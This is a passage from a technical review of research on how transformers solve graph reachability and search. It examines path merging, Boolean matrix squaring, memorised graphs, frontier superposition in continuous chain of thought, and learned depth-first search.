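Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 inputs, 100 from the naive distribution and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. For the model trained on balanced graphs, path merging explained 92% to 99% of the inputs in each group. As a control, they ran the same analysis on a model with random weights and found path merging in 5% of the naive inputs, 5% of those with a lookahead of 1, and none of the others.

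The control shows that the method does not find path merging in every transformer, but the results for the other two models reveal a weakness. The table gives the explained share and the accuracy on the same kind of graph, along with the share of merges that were maximal, meaning that they joined the largest sets available at that layer.

| Training graphs | Test lookahead | Correct | Explained | Maximal merges |
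|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| Balanced | 17 | 98% | 94% | 84% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 17 | 53% | 87% | 80% |
| Naive | 4 | 93% | 97% | 47% |
| Naive | 5 | 26% | 88% | 23% |

The model trained on naive graphs got about three quarters of the examples wrong at a lookahead of 5, yet the analysis counted 88% as explained. Unless the two test samples differed a lot, most of the examples must have been both explained and wrong. By the same reasoning, so were a third or more of the examples when the model trained up to lookahead 12 was tested at a lookahead of 17.

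These models may merge sets along both the right path and the wrong branches, and fail when they have to choose between them. The criteria may also be too lenient. In either case, finding the merges does not establish that they produced the answer. A trained model that fails is a stricter control than an untrained one, and on these figures the method only weakly distinguishes it from a model that succeeds.

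The explained share was also calculated after discarding operations that were neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. The paper acknowledges that the models might use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging. A stronger test would switch off all the discarded operations at once and check whether the models' answers change.

### From lookahead 12 to lookahead 14

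The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 had 99% accuracy at lookahead 13 and 96% at 14. Its accuracy then fell to 84% at 15, 67% at 16 and chance level at 17.

A model that always doubled its reach would behave differently. Starting from single edges, it would cover 2, 4, 8 and then 16 steps, so it would need four doublings for a path of 12 steps. Even if the first of the six layers only put the edges together, the remaining five would allow 32 steps, enough to solve every graph in the test.

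Saparov and colleagues attribute the failure to merges that are not maximal. Suppose node 1 holds {1, 2}, and node 2 could contribute {2, 3}. If node 1 receives only {2}, the merge adds nothing. During training, the model had more layers than it needed for 12 steps, so some merges could add nothing without reducing accuracy. Training therefore did not favor the full doubling that longer searches require.

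This is a sensible explanation for why there was no sharp limit at a power of two, but the share of maximal merges does not predict which model fails. At a lookahead of 17, the share was 80% for the model that was guessing and 84% for the one that was 98% accurate. The location of the wasted merges may matter more, because a single gap on the path can break the chain.

### Path merging compared with a Boolean square

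In a graph with edges 1→2, 2→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 4→6, each node starts with the set of nodes it can reach in at most one step, including itself. These sets are the rows of the adjacency matrix with self-loops. Squaring that matrix with Boolean arithmetic replaces each node's set with the union of the sets of all its members. In path merging, as Saparov and colleagues describe it, a node copies the set of only one other node, which lies at the edge of its own set. The table assumes that node 2 copies from node 3.

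| Node | At most one step | After a Boolean square | After one path merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| 4 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Node 2 misses node 6 because it copied from the other branch. A second squaring gives node 1 all six nodes. A second merge can give node 1 either node 5, by copying from node 2 or 3, or node 6, by copying from node 4, but not both.

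The two methods agree on a chain, where copying from the farthest node in a set gives everything that copying from the others would. They also agree on any tree if each token stores the nodes that can reach it, which the definition of path merging allows. In the example, every node has at most one parent. Node 6 begins with {4, 6}, copies {2, 4} from node 4, and then copies {1, 2} from node 2. It now has every node that leads to it, and squaring the transposed matrix takes just as long to find them.

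This makes the experiments a poor way to distinguish the methods. In a star graph, no node has more than one parent. The same is true of the skeleton of a balanced graph, and only the extra nodes can give a node a second parent. The 128-token input fits 41 edges. With a lookahead of 19, the two main branches use 38 of them, so the hardest graphs are nearly trees.

The architecture also lets a node draw on several sources at once. An attention head that spreads its weight over every node in a set joins the sets those nodes hold. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses this to compute an exact Boolean matrix square with a single one-head layer. Each token has 2n numbers, enough for a full row of the matrix. Attention combines all the stored paths, and a threshold then turns every positive entry back into a 1. The construction finds all reachable pairs in 1 + ⌈log₂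 D⌉ loops, where D is the greatest distance between a reachable pair. Merrill and Sabharwal needed n³ padding tokens for the same operation because their tokens have a fixed width. Both constructions use weights set by hand.

When tokens accept information from every matching source, the reach can even exceed doubling. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, analyse causal transformers that follow a chain of steps. Each token stores a stretch of the chain and takes in every earlier token whose stretch overlaps its own. In the middle of the chain, it can gain one stretch on each side and so triple in length. The number of steps that L layers can follow lies between

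$$2^{L-1}-1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2},$$

depending on the order in which the prompt lists the steps. For three layers, this means three or four steps, and a trained three-layer model reached the maximum. A growth rate between two and three per layer is therefore compatible with several ways of joining sets.

The reconstruction method does not settle how many sources the trained models use. It can record a token receiving information from several others in one layer, but the published shares count individual merges, not how often a node joined all the sets that a Boolean square would join.

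The method may also miss some merges because it changes one attention weight at a time. In a Boolean square, more than one intermediate node can often show that one node reaches another. If node 1 can reach node 4 through both node 2 and node 3, removing either source changes little, and neither may pass the threshold. A model that computes the full square could therefore look like one that makes a few selective merges. Lower thresholds would reveal more merges but also let in more noise.

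The analysis also can't confirm that the model searches from all nodes simultaneously. Full matrix powering would require the model to fill in the sets of unrelated nodes too, but the criterion for an explained input refers only to nodes on the path from the start to the goal, and the last stage of the method removes operations that don't contribute to the output.

Path merging shares the most distinctive step of matrix squaring, combining two results that each cover several edges. A frontier search never does this, and the search described in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) does it only at the final token. The evidence supports such a step in Saparov and colleagues' models but does not show that the models compute a matrix power for all pairs of nodes. The drop between lookaheads 14 and 17 counts against uniform repeated squaring in at least one of them.

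### Larger graphs and larger models

The paper's title refers to a different set of experiments, in which Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs of increasing size. They trained from 14 random starting points for each size, with 236 million examples per run, and counted a run as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5%. The success rate fell towards zero as the graphs approached 50 nodes.

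Making the model larger did not help. With graphs of up to 31 nodes, and models of 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, the larger models got through the first phase of learning sooner, but then stayed on a plateau for a time that was not clearly related to their size. Causal models with rotary position codes, a common choice in language models, had the same difficulty with larger graphs, as did models that read each edge as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

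Letting the model write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but larger graphs were still harder. In one version, the model had to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backtracks. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but larger graphs took more training. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. In another version, the model alternated between selecting a visited node with an unvisited neighbour and naming that neighbour. This also became harder as graphs grew, and larger models did not help.

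These findings are about small models from 2024 with a fixed training budget. The 41-node model that reached 97% or more on nearly all tests had seen almost four times as many examples as the models in the scaling experiment, so failed runs in that experiment may only have needed more training. The paper nevertheless suggests that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. That is a large extrapolation from models of at most 60 million parameters, and the paper's conclusion acknowledges that much larger models might behave differently.

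### Why the balanced graphs helped

Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) is the closest reply, though it was nearly finished before Frydenlund learned of the earlier paper. It studies star graphs in which a causal model must write out the whole arm that leads to the goal. During training, the model sees the correct previous node at each step, so it can predict almost every node by looking up a single edge. Only the first node of the arm requires a search, and that one token per example is evidently too weak a signal. In the basic version, no run learned to choose the arm better than chance, even on graphs of nine nodes.

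Several small changes made the task learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the previous nodes during training;
- asking the model to rank all the nodes still to come;
- training on certain trees and testing on stars;
- naming any node on the arm as the goal, or varying the length of the arms.

Frydenlund argues that they all work by training the model on smaller versions of the same search. None of them scaled well. With two arms and a mixture of hidden and replaced nodes, all five runs succeeded when the arms had seven nodes, but only three succeeded with nine nodes and one with twelve.

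This suggests a different reason why the balanced distribution works. Saparov and colleagues designed it to remove shortcuts, but it also contains every lookahead from 1 upwards, so it includes easier searches of the same kind as the hard ones. Their results for a model trained on star graphs support Frydenlund's view. Star graphs contain obvious clues, such as a start node with no incoming edges, but they came in all lengths, and the model scored at least 92% on balanced graphs of every lookahead. It scored 65% on naive graphs, which suggests that variety of length is not sufficient. Training on balanced graphs with only long lookaheads would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the easier searches while still excluding the shortcuts.

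Frydenlund also found, independently, that models succeeded less often on larger graphs and that success varied widely between random starting points. These models were causal, used a different optimiser and saw at most 100 million examples, so the difficulty does not depend on one particular setup. The findings corroborate the scaling results, but they are only success rates, so they do not directly show whether the models merge paths.

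### Later training successes

Saparov and colleagues suggested trying looped transformers or a curriculum that moves from easy examples to hard ones. Later researchers have had success with each, though in settings that differ from the original task. Yang and colleagues' looped block handled very long chains, but only in undirected graphs and mostly when its weights started close to the solution. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a curriculum can work for a simplified model that explores a tree it cannot see in advance. Training begins with trees of depth 1 and moves to depth 2 once the success rate is high enough, and the learned search then works on deeper trees too.

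Transformers that write out intermediate steps have also done better than those in the original experiments. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) trained transformers to decide reachability in random directed acyclic graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. With a scratchpad whose length grows in proportion to |E| log |V|, for |E| edges and |V| nodes, accuracy was perfect at every size. The question there was yes or no, and the model could write out far more than one step before answering. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theory of depth-first search on directed graphs, covering how a transformer can carry it out, how training can find it and how additional layers make it more efficient. The model in that work also writes down its search as it goes, so a researcher can check most of the intermediate results in the text without a probe.

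## Graphs stored in the weights instead of given as input

The models that merged paths received a new graph in every prompt. A model can also learn one fixed graph during training and then receive only the names of two nodes, much as a language model answers questions about facts it has memorised.

When the graph is stored in the weights, a model can answer correctly from a memorized table instead of computing reachability. A graph of 100 nodes has 9,900 ordered pairs of different nodes, so a table of all the answers fits easily into the weights. A model with such a table needs only one lookup however far apart the nodes are, so its depth no longer limits the distance it can handle. Researchers also can't test the model on an unfamiliar graph, as Ye and colleagues did with chains and cliques, because the graph isn't part of the input.

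If a model gives a correct answer that was not in its training data, the edges must have been combined either during training, which would leave the result in the weights, or while the model was answering. Only a model that combines edges while answering does matrix powering in the sense of the earlier sections.

### ALPINE: learning paths through one graph

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on paths through a single directed graph of 100 to 500 nodes. Each training line contains a start node, a goal node and then a path between them, so a path from 4 to 9 through 6 becomes "4 9 4 6 9". In the test, the model receives a new pair, such as "4 8", and must write a valid path.

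A model can solve this task by always moving to a node that has an edge from the current node and can reach the goal. Let A be the adjacency matrix, and let R be a reachability matrix with a 1 in row t, column k when k can reach t. From node i with goal t, the next node can be any k for which A(i, k) and R(t, k) are both 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can store both matrices and follow this rule, if the length of its token vectors grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Longer paths don't require more layers because the model writes one node at a time.

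To find out what training puts into the two matrices, they analysed a simplified model that scores each candidate k by

$$W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k}.$$

The first term comes from the feed-forward network and depends on the current node. The second comes from attention to the goal. If the training data contain paths to t but k is never the next node on any of them, training keeps lowering the second term for k, even if k can reach t.

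An experiment with a ten-node graph confirmed this. One training set contained only single edges, another added 20% of the longer paths, and a third contained all paths. The first matrix matched A in all three cases, while the second matched only the reachable pairs that appeared in the training set used.

Full one-layer models behaved similarly. Almost all their attention went to the goal, and the part of the output that depended on the current node closely matched A for 100 nodes. In the part that depended on the goal, reachable pairs not observed in the data received almost the same average weight as pairs with no path. The two parts can only be separated approximately, because the feed-forward network processes both nodes together, but the approximation was fairly close.

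### What a table of observed pairs leaves out

In a graph with edges 1→2 and 2→3, a model trained on the two lines "1 2 1 2" and "2 3 2 3" must find a path from 1 to 3. The table compares the two candidates for the next node. Every node counts as able to reach itself.

| Next node | Edge from 1? | Can reach 3? | Seen as a next node on a path to 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |

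With the true reachability matrix, only node 2 meets both conditions. In the training data, however, every path to node 3 that includes node 2 starts at node 2, so each candidate meets only one condition. If the simplified model starts with all weights at zero, the symmetry of the two lines keeps the scores equal. The model then chooses node 2 half the time and otherwise goes straight to node 3, along an edge that does not exist.

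The missing fact is in the weights, because row 2 of the first matrix records the edge from 2 to 3. But the model reads only row 1 of that matrix and row 3 of the other. To compute the transitive closure, it would also have to use row 2, since the entry of A² for nodes 1 and 3 is A(1, 2) × A(2, 3) = 1.

If the training data also includes the line "4 3 4 2 3", where node 2 is on the path to 3, the model can get from 1 to 3 even though no training path led from 1 to 3. The model may therefore need only one stored edge and one stored reachable pair to succeed on a new pair.

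Wang and colleagues sorted the test pairs by the number of edges from the start to the nearest node that the training data had shown on a path to the goal. Accuracy was usually much lower for pairs where this number was two or more, even in models with six layers and six heads. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, using one-layer models on 100-node graphs. They trained the models on every edge and on paths for 10% of the reachable pairs.

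| Edges to the nearest node shown for the goal | Standard training | Also predicting the node after next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 95% |
| 1 | 87% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 73% |
| 3 or more | 31% | 44% |

These graphs have many routes between most pairs of nodes, so a model that picks any neighbour of the current node will often be on a path to the goal. The 64% is therefore not evidence that standard training taught the model some transitivity.

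The last column shows the version that did best at two edges among those that predicted two nodes at once. During training, an additional component turns the prediction for the next node into one for the node after it. In the simplified theory, this component approximates A, and components that predict further ahead approximate higher powers of A. These components help the model learn that a node leads to the goal if it has an edge to another node that does. In a simplified model with the component fixed at A, the average weight was 0.63 for observed reachable pairs, 0.34 for unobserved pairs that the theory predicted the model could learn, and −0.01 for the rest.

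Zhong and colleagues use the additional component only in training. Multiplication by A helps fill in the stored table, but the finished model looks up its answers the same way as before.

Wang and colleagues attribute the missing pairs to the standard loss. The loss is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in the training data, so giving weight to unobserved pairs would raise it. This argument applies only to combinations of current node and goal that occur in the data. For all other combinations, any output is optimal, as Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in a later theorem in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. Whether the model answers correctly for those combinations therefore depends on how it stores the graph.

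### Grids and separate chains

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, reduced the task to a yes/no question. Given two nodes of a fixed directed graph, a four-layer transformer predicted whether the first could reach the second. They trained it on nearly all pairs and tested it on a few connected pairs at least two edges apart, the same pairs in reverse order, and some pairs with no path in either direction.

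They compared grids with sets of separate chains. In a two-dimensional grid, the node at (2, 3) has edges to the nodes at (3, 3) and (2, 4). Grids with more dimensions work the same way, and a one-dimensional grid is a single chain.

Roy and Saparov varied the size of the token embeddings from 32 to 1,024 numbers. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, test accuracy was nearly perfect, and larger embeddings lowered the test loss. On ten chains of ten nodes each, the models also learned nearly all the training pairs, but the test loss kept rising. Larger embeddings raised it further and did not improve test accuracy, which suggests that the models were memorising pairs.

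The next table shows how the results varied by graph type, for graphs with 100 nodes and embeddings of 256 numbers. The number of connected pairs follows from how each graph is built.

| Graph | Connected ordered pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 4,950 | close to 100% |
| Two-dimensional grid | 2,925 | close to 100% |
| Five-dimensional grid | 1,418 | much lower than for one chain |
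| Five chains | 950 | close to 100% |
| Ten chains | 450 | about 80% |
| Twenty chains | 200 | lower still |

Adding nodes helped more than enlarging the model. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 nodes and 80% for 100, but close to 100% for 200 or more. Going from 100 to 400 nodes also improved results for higher-dimensional grids and graphs with more chains. Enlarging the embeddings to 1,024 dimensions made little difference.

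The scores of 60% and 80% are worse than they look, because most of the test pairs are unconnected. A model that always answered no would score between 67% and 83%, depending on whether the test set follows the paper's text or its pseudocode, which describe different proportions. The smallest chain graph was also at a disadvantage, because it has only 60 connected pairs that are two or more edges apart, and at least a third of them were held out of training for the test set. With 800 nodes, only about one in a thousand such pairs were held out.

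### Coordinates instead of matrix powers

A model that stores each node's position can easily answer reachability questions about a grid. Node (2, 3) can reach (4, 7) because neither coordinate decreases, but it can't reach (5, 1) because the second coordinate decreases. Two comparisons are enough to answer any such question without matrix multiplication, however far apart the nodes are. Roy and Saparov suggest that their models learn coordinates of this kind. They argue that separate chains are harder because no similarly simple coordinates exist for them.

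However, two coordinates are also enough for any number of separate chains, by the paper's own definition of a grid graph. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, one can use these:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both coordinates increase along each chain. Between a node in one chain and a node in the other, one coordinate always increases while the other decreases, so the rule correctly gives no path. With more than two chains, the chains are ordered one way in the first coordinate and in reverse in the second.

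The number of dimensions therefore can't explain why ten chains were harder than a two-dimensional grid. A likelier reason is that the grid has more than six times as many connected pairs to learn from. The number of coordinates also seems to matter, since the five-dimensional grid was harder than the five chains despite having more connected pairs. The evidence for coordinates is indirect because it consists of accuracy and loss curves rather than positions read from the trained embeddings.

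More direct evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a model learns to compare neighbouring items in an ordered list and must then compare distant ones. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer models on lists of 10 to 20 items. At the point in training when the models did best on distant pairs, the embeddings lay roughly along a line in the right order. For 15 items, the correlation between position on the line and true rank was 0.96.

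The models were also more confident about items that were farther apart. We would expect the opposite from a model that chains comparisons, because each additional step could introduce an error. If a model places items along a line, distant items are easier to tell apart. Comparing accuracy at different distances could therefore also help distinguish coordinates from powering in reachability models. However, these lists have no unconnected pairs, so one coordinate is enough for them.

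Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, found the same distance effect for a fixed list of seven items. They also trained models on lists that changed with every prompt, with the comparisons between neighbours stated in the prompt. When the training questions covered only neighbours, these models learned to copy the stated comparisons. On distant pairs, they did better than chance only if the pair included the first or last item. Such pairs require no chaining, because an item at the end of the list has the same result in every comparison. A model's ability to make inferences about a stored graph therefore doesn't reliably predict its ability to do so for a graph in its input.

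### What would show that a model combines edges

At a minimum, a model should answer correctly for pairs whose connecting path never appeared whole in training. Roy and Saparov's test is weaker. If the pair (3, 7) in a chain is withheld from training, the training data will usually still include (2, 7) and (3, 8), whose paths contain the entire route from 3 to 7. A stricter test would choose an edge in the middle of the chain and withhold every connected pair whose path crosses it, except the edge itself.

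Even success on entirely new paths does not show that the model combines edges when it answers. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had transformers memorise star graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They trained the models on every edge, in both directions, and on questions about 75% of the arms. Each question gave the model the node at the tip of an arm, and the model had to name the arm's first node, next to the centre. Accuracy reached 100% in some settings on the remaining arms, which the models had seen only as separate edges. Frydenlund's basic models had failed at much the same task on nine-node graphs when the graph was in the prompt.

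After training, the tip and the first node of the same arm had similar embeddings, so the model could pick the node beside the centre that best matched the tip instead of following the arm back through several lookups. This similarity arose even in models trained on edges alone.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues connect such embeddings to matrix powers. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues dominate high powers of A, and the embeddings tend to lie mostly along similar directions. Training may therefore produce an approximate summary of many multiplications by A, which the model uses in a single step.

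The looped models of Kohli and colleagues give stronger evidence of composition at run time. They trained models on 40,000 facts, each linking two entities by a named relation, and on questions that combine two facts. Five per cent of the facts appeared on their own but never in the training questions. Looped models eventually learned to combine these facts too, and the intermediate entity became readable before the answer did. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers did not learn to do this. In the eight-layer model, the intermediate entity was often readable, but the model failed at the second step, probably because its later layers had never stored the facts needed for it.

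*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Its GPT-2-like models could combine such facts after training on them in the second-step position. But these questions specify the relation to follow at each step, so the model needs to do a series of lookups from one starting entity. It does not have to find a route or compute reachability for all pairs.

Another test would be to teach a trained model one new edge and then ask about longer routes that use it. A model that combines edges at run time should find those routes immediately, while one that stores a table of answers would change its answer only for the pair it was taught. The test must also include questions about unrelated nodes, because a changed answer could be a side effect of the edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found that editing a single fact can distort the embeddings of an entire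 stored graph.

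## Other learned methods: frontiers, backward chaining and spectral distances

When the prompt contains the graph, a model has to work out its answer from the edges, but not for every pair of nodes. It can search outwards from the start node, trace edges backwards from the goal, or compare distances between learned coordinates. These methods need less computation than matrix powering, and some produce hidden states that look much like parts of a matrix power.

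### Holding a frontier in one vector

Most research on frontiers concerns continuous chain of thought. The model appends its last hidden state to the input, as if it were another token, and runs again, instead of writing its intermediate steps as words. The best-known version is Coconut, and the appended vectors are called thoughts. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed how a two-layer transformer could search a directed graph this way. The prompt lists the edges, two candidate nodes and a start node, and the model must name the candidate that the start node can reach.

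Suppose each node v has an embedding $u_v$ of length 1, and all the embeddings are at right angles to one another. A sum of embeddings can then represent a set of nodes. After c thoughts, the vector is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the frontier, the set of nodes within c edges of the start. (Many papers use "frontier" only for the newest of these nodes.) The inner product of $t_c$ and $u_v$ is positive if v is in the set and zero if it isn't, so the sum keeps the nodes distinct. This requires a vector with at least as many dimensions as there are nodes.

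Each new thought extends the frontier by one edge:

1. The first layer copies the two nodes of each edge to a marker token that follows the edge.
2. In the second layer, the current thought is the query and the start nodes of the edges are the keys. Attention therefore goes to edges that start in the frontier, and the layer adds their end nodes to the sum.
3. The feed-forward network removes small leftovers and gives the remaining nodes equal weights.

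In a graph with the edges 1→2, 2→3, 2→4, 3→5 and 4→6, a search from node 1 holds {1}, then {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3, 4}, then all six nodes. If A includes self-loops, these sets match the positions of the positive entries in the first row of successive powers of A. Repeatedly multiplying a single list by A produces the same sets.

Zhu and colleagues trained such a model on questions that needed three or four steps. It was almost always right, while a 12-layer model that wrote its steps as words was right 83% of the time. When the trained model generated its first thought, edges that started in the frontier received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth thought, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12. The model gave more attention to the newest nodes and to those on the correct path, so its frontier was far from the even mixture in the formula.

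### The cost and reach of a frontier

The table compares a frontier search with repeated squaring on a directed chain of 1,000 nodes. It counts one operation per edge for each frontier step and n³ multiplications for each matrix product.

| | Frontier from one node | Repeated squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Steps to cover 999 edges | 999 | 10 |
| Operations | about 1 million | about 10 billion |
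| Pairs answered | those with the chosen start node | all |

The frontier needs about 10,000 times less work, but its steps must run one after another. The two-layer model runs both layers for each thought, so it would need almost 2,000 layer computations in sequence. Seven layers are enough in the disentangled transformer of Ye and colleagues.

A frontier model can hold high powers of A without multiplying two matrices. Izermine, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning*, construct a model whose state changes continuously, at a rate given by the adjacency matrix times the state. After one unit of time, the weight of node v is

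$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}\,W_k(r,v),$$

where $W_k(r,v)$ is the number of k-step walks from the start r to v, and λ is a positive constant. Every power of A contributes to this sum, but each acts on a single start node. When a computer approximates the continuous change with N separate steps, only nodes within N edges get a positive weight. The reach therefore still grows by one edge per step.

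### When training finds the frontier

The training examples for Coconut name only one correct next node at each step, so it isn't obvious why a model would keep several nodes. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation. They analyse a simplified second layer in which a number μ controls how strongly the thought attends to edges that start in the frontier. If $\lambda_v$ is the weight of node v, the new weight is

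$$\lambda_v + \mu\sum_{u\to v}\lambda_u.$$

This multiplies the list of weights by I + μA. A node with two incoming edges from the frontier gains more weight than a node with one, and the softmax in the output amplifies the difference. If the correct node has fewer such edges than a competing node, increasing μ too far favours the competing node. Training then settles at a finite μ, which leaves several nodes with comparable weights.

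The corresponding attention gap in the trained model did level off, after about 125 passes through the data. After learning to generate two thoughts, the model also extended the frontier correctly in a third and fourth. The limit on μ may not be essential, though. The gap kept growing when the loss rewarded every node in the frontier, yet a model trained on randomly chosen newest nodes in the earlier paper was also almost always right.

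The proof assumes that the first layer already copies the edges and that earlier training stages have produced a correct frontier. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, ask whether training can build the whole sequence. In their model, each of D layers extends the frontier by one edge within a single run. The graphs are random, and sparse enough that the search from any node looks like a tree.

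The residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, plays the part of the self-loops here. Without it, attention would replace the frontier with the newest nodes and forget the rest. In the experiments, removing the connection lowered the cosine similarity between the first layer's output and the ideal frontier from 0.91 to 0.27. (A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match.)

Gu and Fu then compared losses. One kind compares the state after every layer with the correct frontier, and another compares only the last state. They prove that the first can train all the layers in order, provided that the weights start close enough to a symmetric arrangement. With the second, the training signal for layer c shrinks in proportion to

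$$(np)^{-(D-c-2)/2},$$

where np is the average number of outgoing edges per node. In three-layer models on 50-node graphs, the final similarity was about 0.7 with the layer-by-layer loss and about 0.36 with the final loss alone. The paper's abstract and results section swap the predicted and measured values, but these differ by only 0.02.

The experiment supports the formula less than this agreement suggests. The predictions use a coefficient from the trained models, so they don't test whether training would produce that coefficient. With three layers and two outgoing edges per node, the formula reduces the signal by a factor of only 1.4 at the first layer and doesn't reduce it at the second. It also predicts the weakest signal in the earliest layers, but the paper reports that the later layers stalled. The experiment shows that the final loss did badly, but not that the proposed mechanism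 caused this.

Other frontier-like models have learned from a loss on the final answer alone. Izermine and colleagues trained a two-layer model this way, with five updates to its state. Accuracy on the same kind of reachability question rose from 12% with one update to about 97% with five or more. The intermediate states increasingly separated reachable nodes from unreachable ones. This model uses the same weights for every update, and its training often starts from a partly revealed answer, which makes some examples easier. Gu and Fu's negative result may not apply under these conditions.

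### Whether the answer depends on the frontier

A readable frontier can also be irrelevant to the answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 in the Coconut style and trained a control on the same curriculum. The control had learned filler tokens in place of thoughts, so it couldn't feed one thought into the next. The same apparent frontier appeared in both models. Removing the thoughts from the Coconut model lowered its accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%. Patching correct thoughts into a run on a different prompt did nothing to restore the original answer, but patching in the prompt tokens restored it.

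*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found the same in GPT-2 and three other pretrained models. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the correct answer was already dominant before the first thought. Models trained from scratch behaved differently. With two layers, accuracy was 94.5% with the thoughts and 13.8% without them.

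A score of 13.8% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, so the model must often have named some other node. Removing the thoughts may therefore also have disrupted how it produces answers. But a drop of 80 points is still good evidence that small models trained from scratch, like those of Zhu and colleagues, need their thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that widening the hidden state helped these models much more than adding layers, as one would expect if a single vector has to hold many nodes.

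### Depth-first search, written out move by move

A model that writes its steps as ordinary tokens outputs one node at a time, so it can't represent a whole frontier in a single token. It can instead follow one branch and turn back at a dead end. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi) shows that two layers are enough for this kind of depth-first search.

The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the tokens record whole edges and whole moves. The second layer has two heads:

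- The forward head gives a high score to every node that the current node has an edge to, and subtracts the score of any node already visited.
- The backtracking head gives a lower score to the node from which the search first entered the current one.

The highest score therefore goes to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise to the node the search should return to. In the six-node example above, a search from node 1 for node 6 might visit 2, 3 and 5, return through 3 to 2, and then visit 4 and 6. When the search returns to node 2, the forward head cancels node 3 but still gives node 4 a high score, so the search moves to 4 instead of going back to 1.

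A single layer can also do this, but only if it is very large. Ma and Sojoudi prove that on dense graphs with N nodes, the product of its number of heads, width and bits of precision must grow in proportion to N². With two layers, growth in proportion to N log N is enough.

More layers let the model look ahead before it moves. For k ≥ 3, the paper constructs a k-layer model that checks whether any unvisited neighbour leads to the goal within a total of

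$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps. This gives two steps with three layers, five with five layers and 129 with ten. In the example, three layers are enough for the model to see at node 2 that node 4 leads straight to the goal, so it skips the other branch.

To look ahead, the model stores a list of reachable nodes for both ends of every edge. The second layer fills these lists with direct neighbours. Each of the next k − 3 layers replaces each list with the combined lists of the nodes on it, doubling its radius, so these layers amount to repeated squaring. The last layer picks the move. A transformer could therefore use matrix powering to choose each move while its written output looked like an ordinary depth-first search.

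No one has shown that training finds this deeper construction. The learning proof covers only the two-layer model, with the first layer held fixed, along with the part of the second layer that determines what each head adds or subtracts. Training adjusts only where the two heads attend, starting from small symmetric weights. The training graphs all have the same shape, a short chain leading to a node with several dead-end branches. The loss is averaged over every numbering of the nodes. Under these conditions, the model learns to make valid moves on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with cycles.

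In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained model eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 test situations, drawn from 300 random graphs. It was slowest to learn situations where the current node also had an edge back to the node the search came from. The generalisation is impressive for a model trained on graphs of a single shape, but the fixed parts already supply much of the algorithm, including the subtraction of visited nodes.

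Written depth-first search is slower than powering, since it can take up to 2(n − 1) moves on a graph of n nodes, but it only has to keep track of one branch and the nodes it has visited.

### Backward chaining on trees

In a tree with edges leading away from the root, every node except the root has exactly one parent. A model can therefore start at the goal and keep looking up the parent until it reaches the root, whereas a search from the root would have to choose between branches. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues found that a trained transformer searches backward from the goal in this way.

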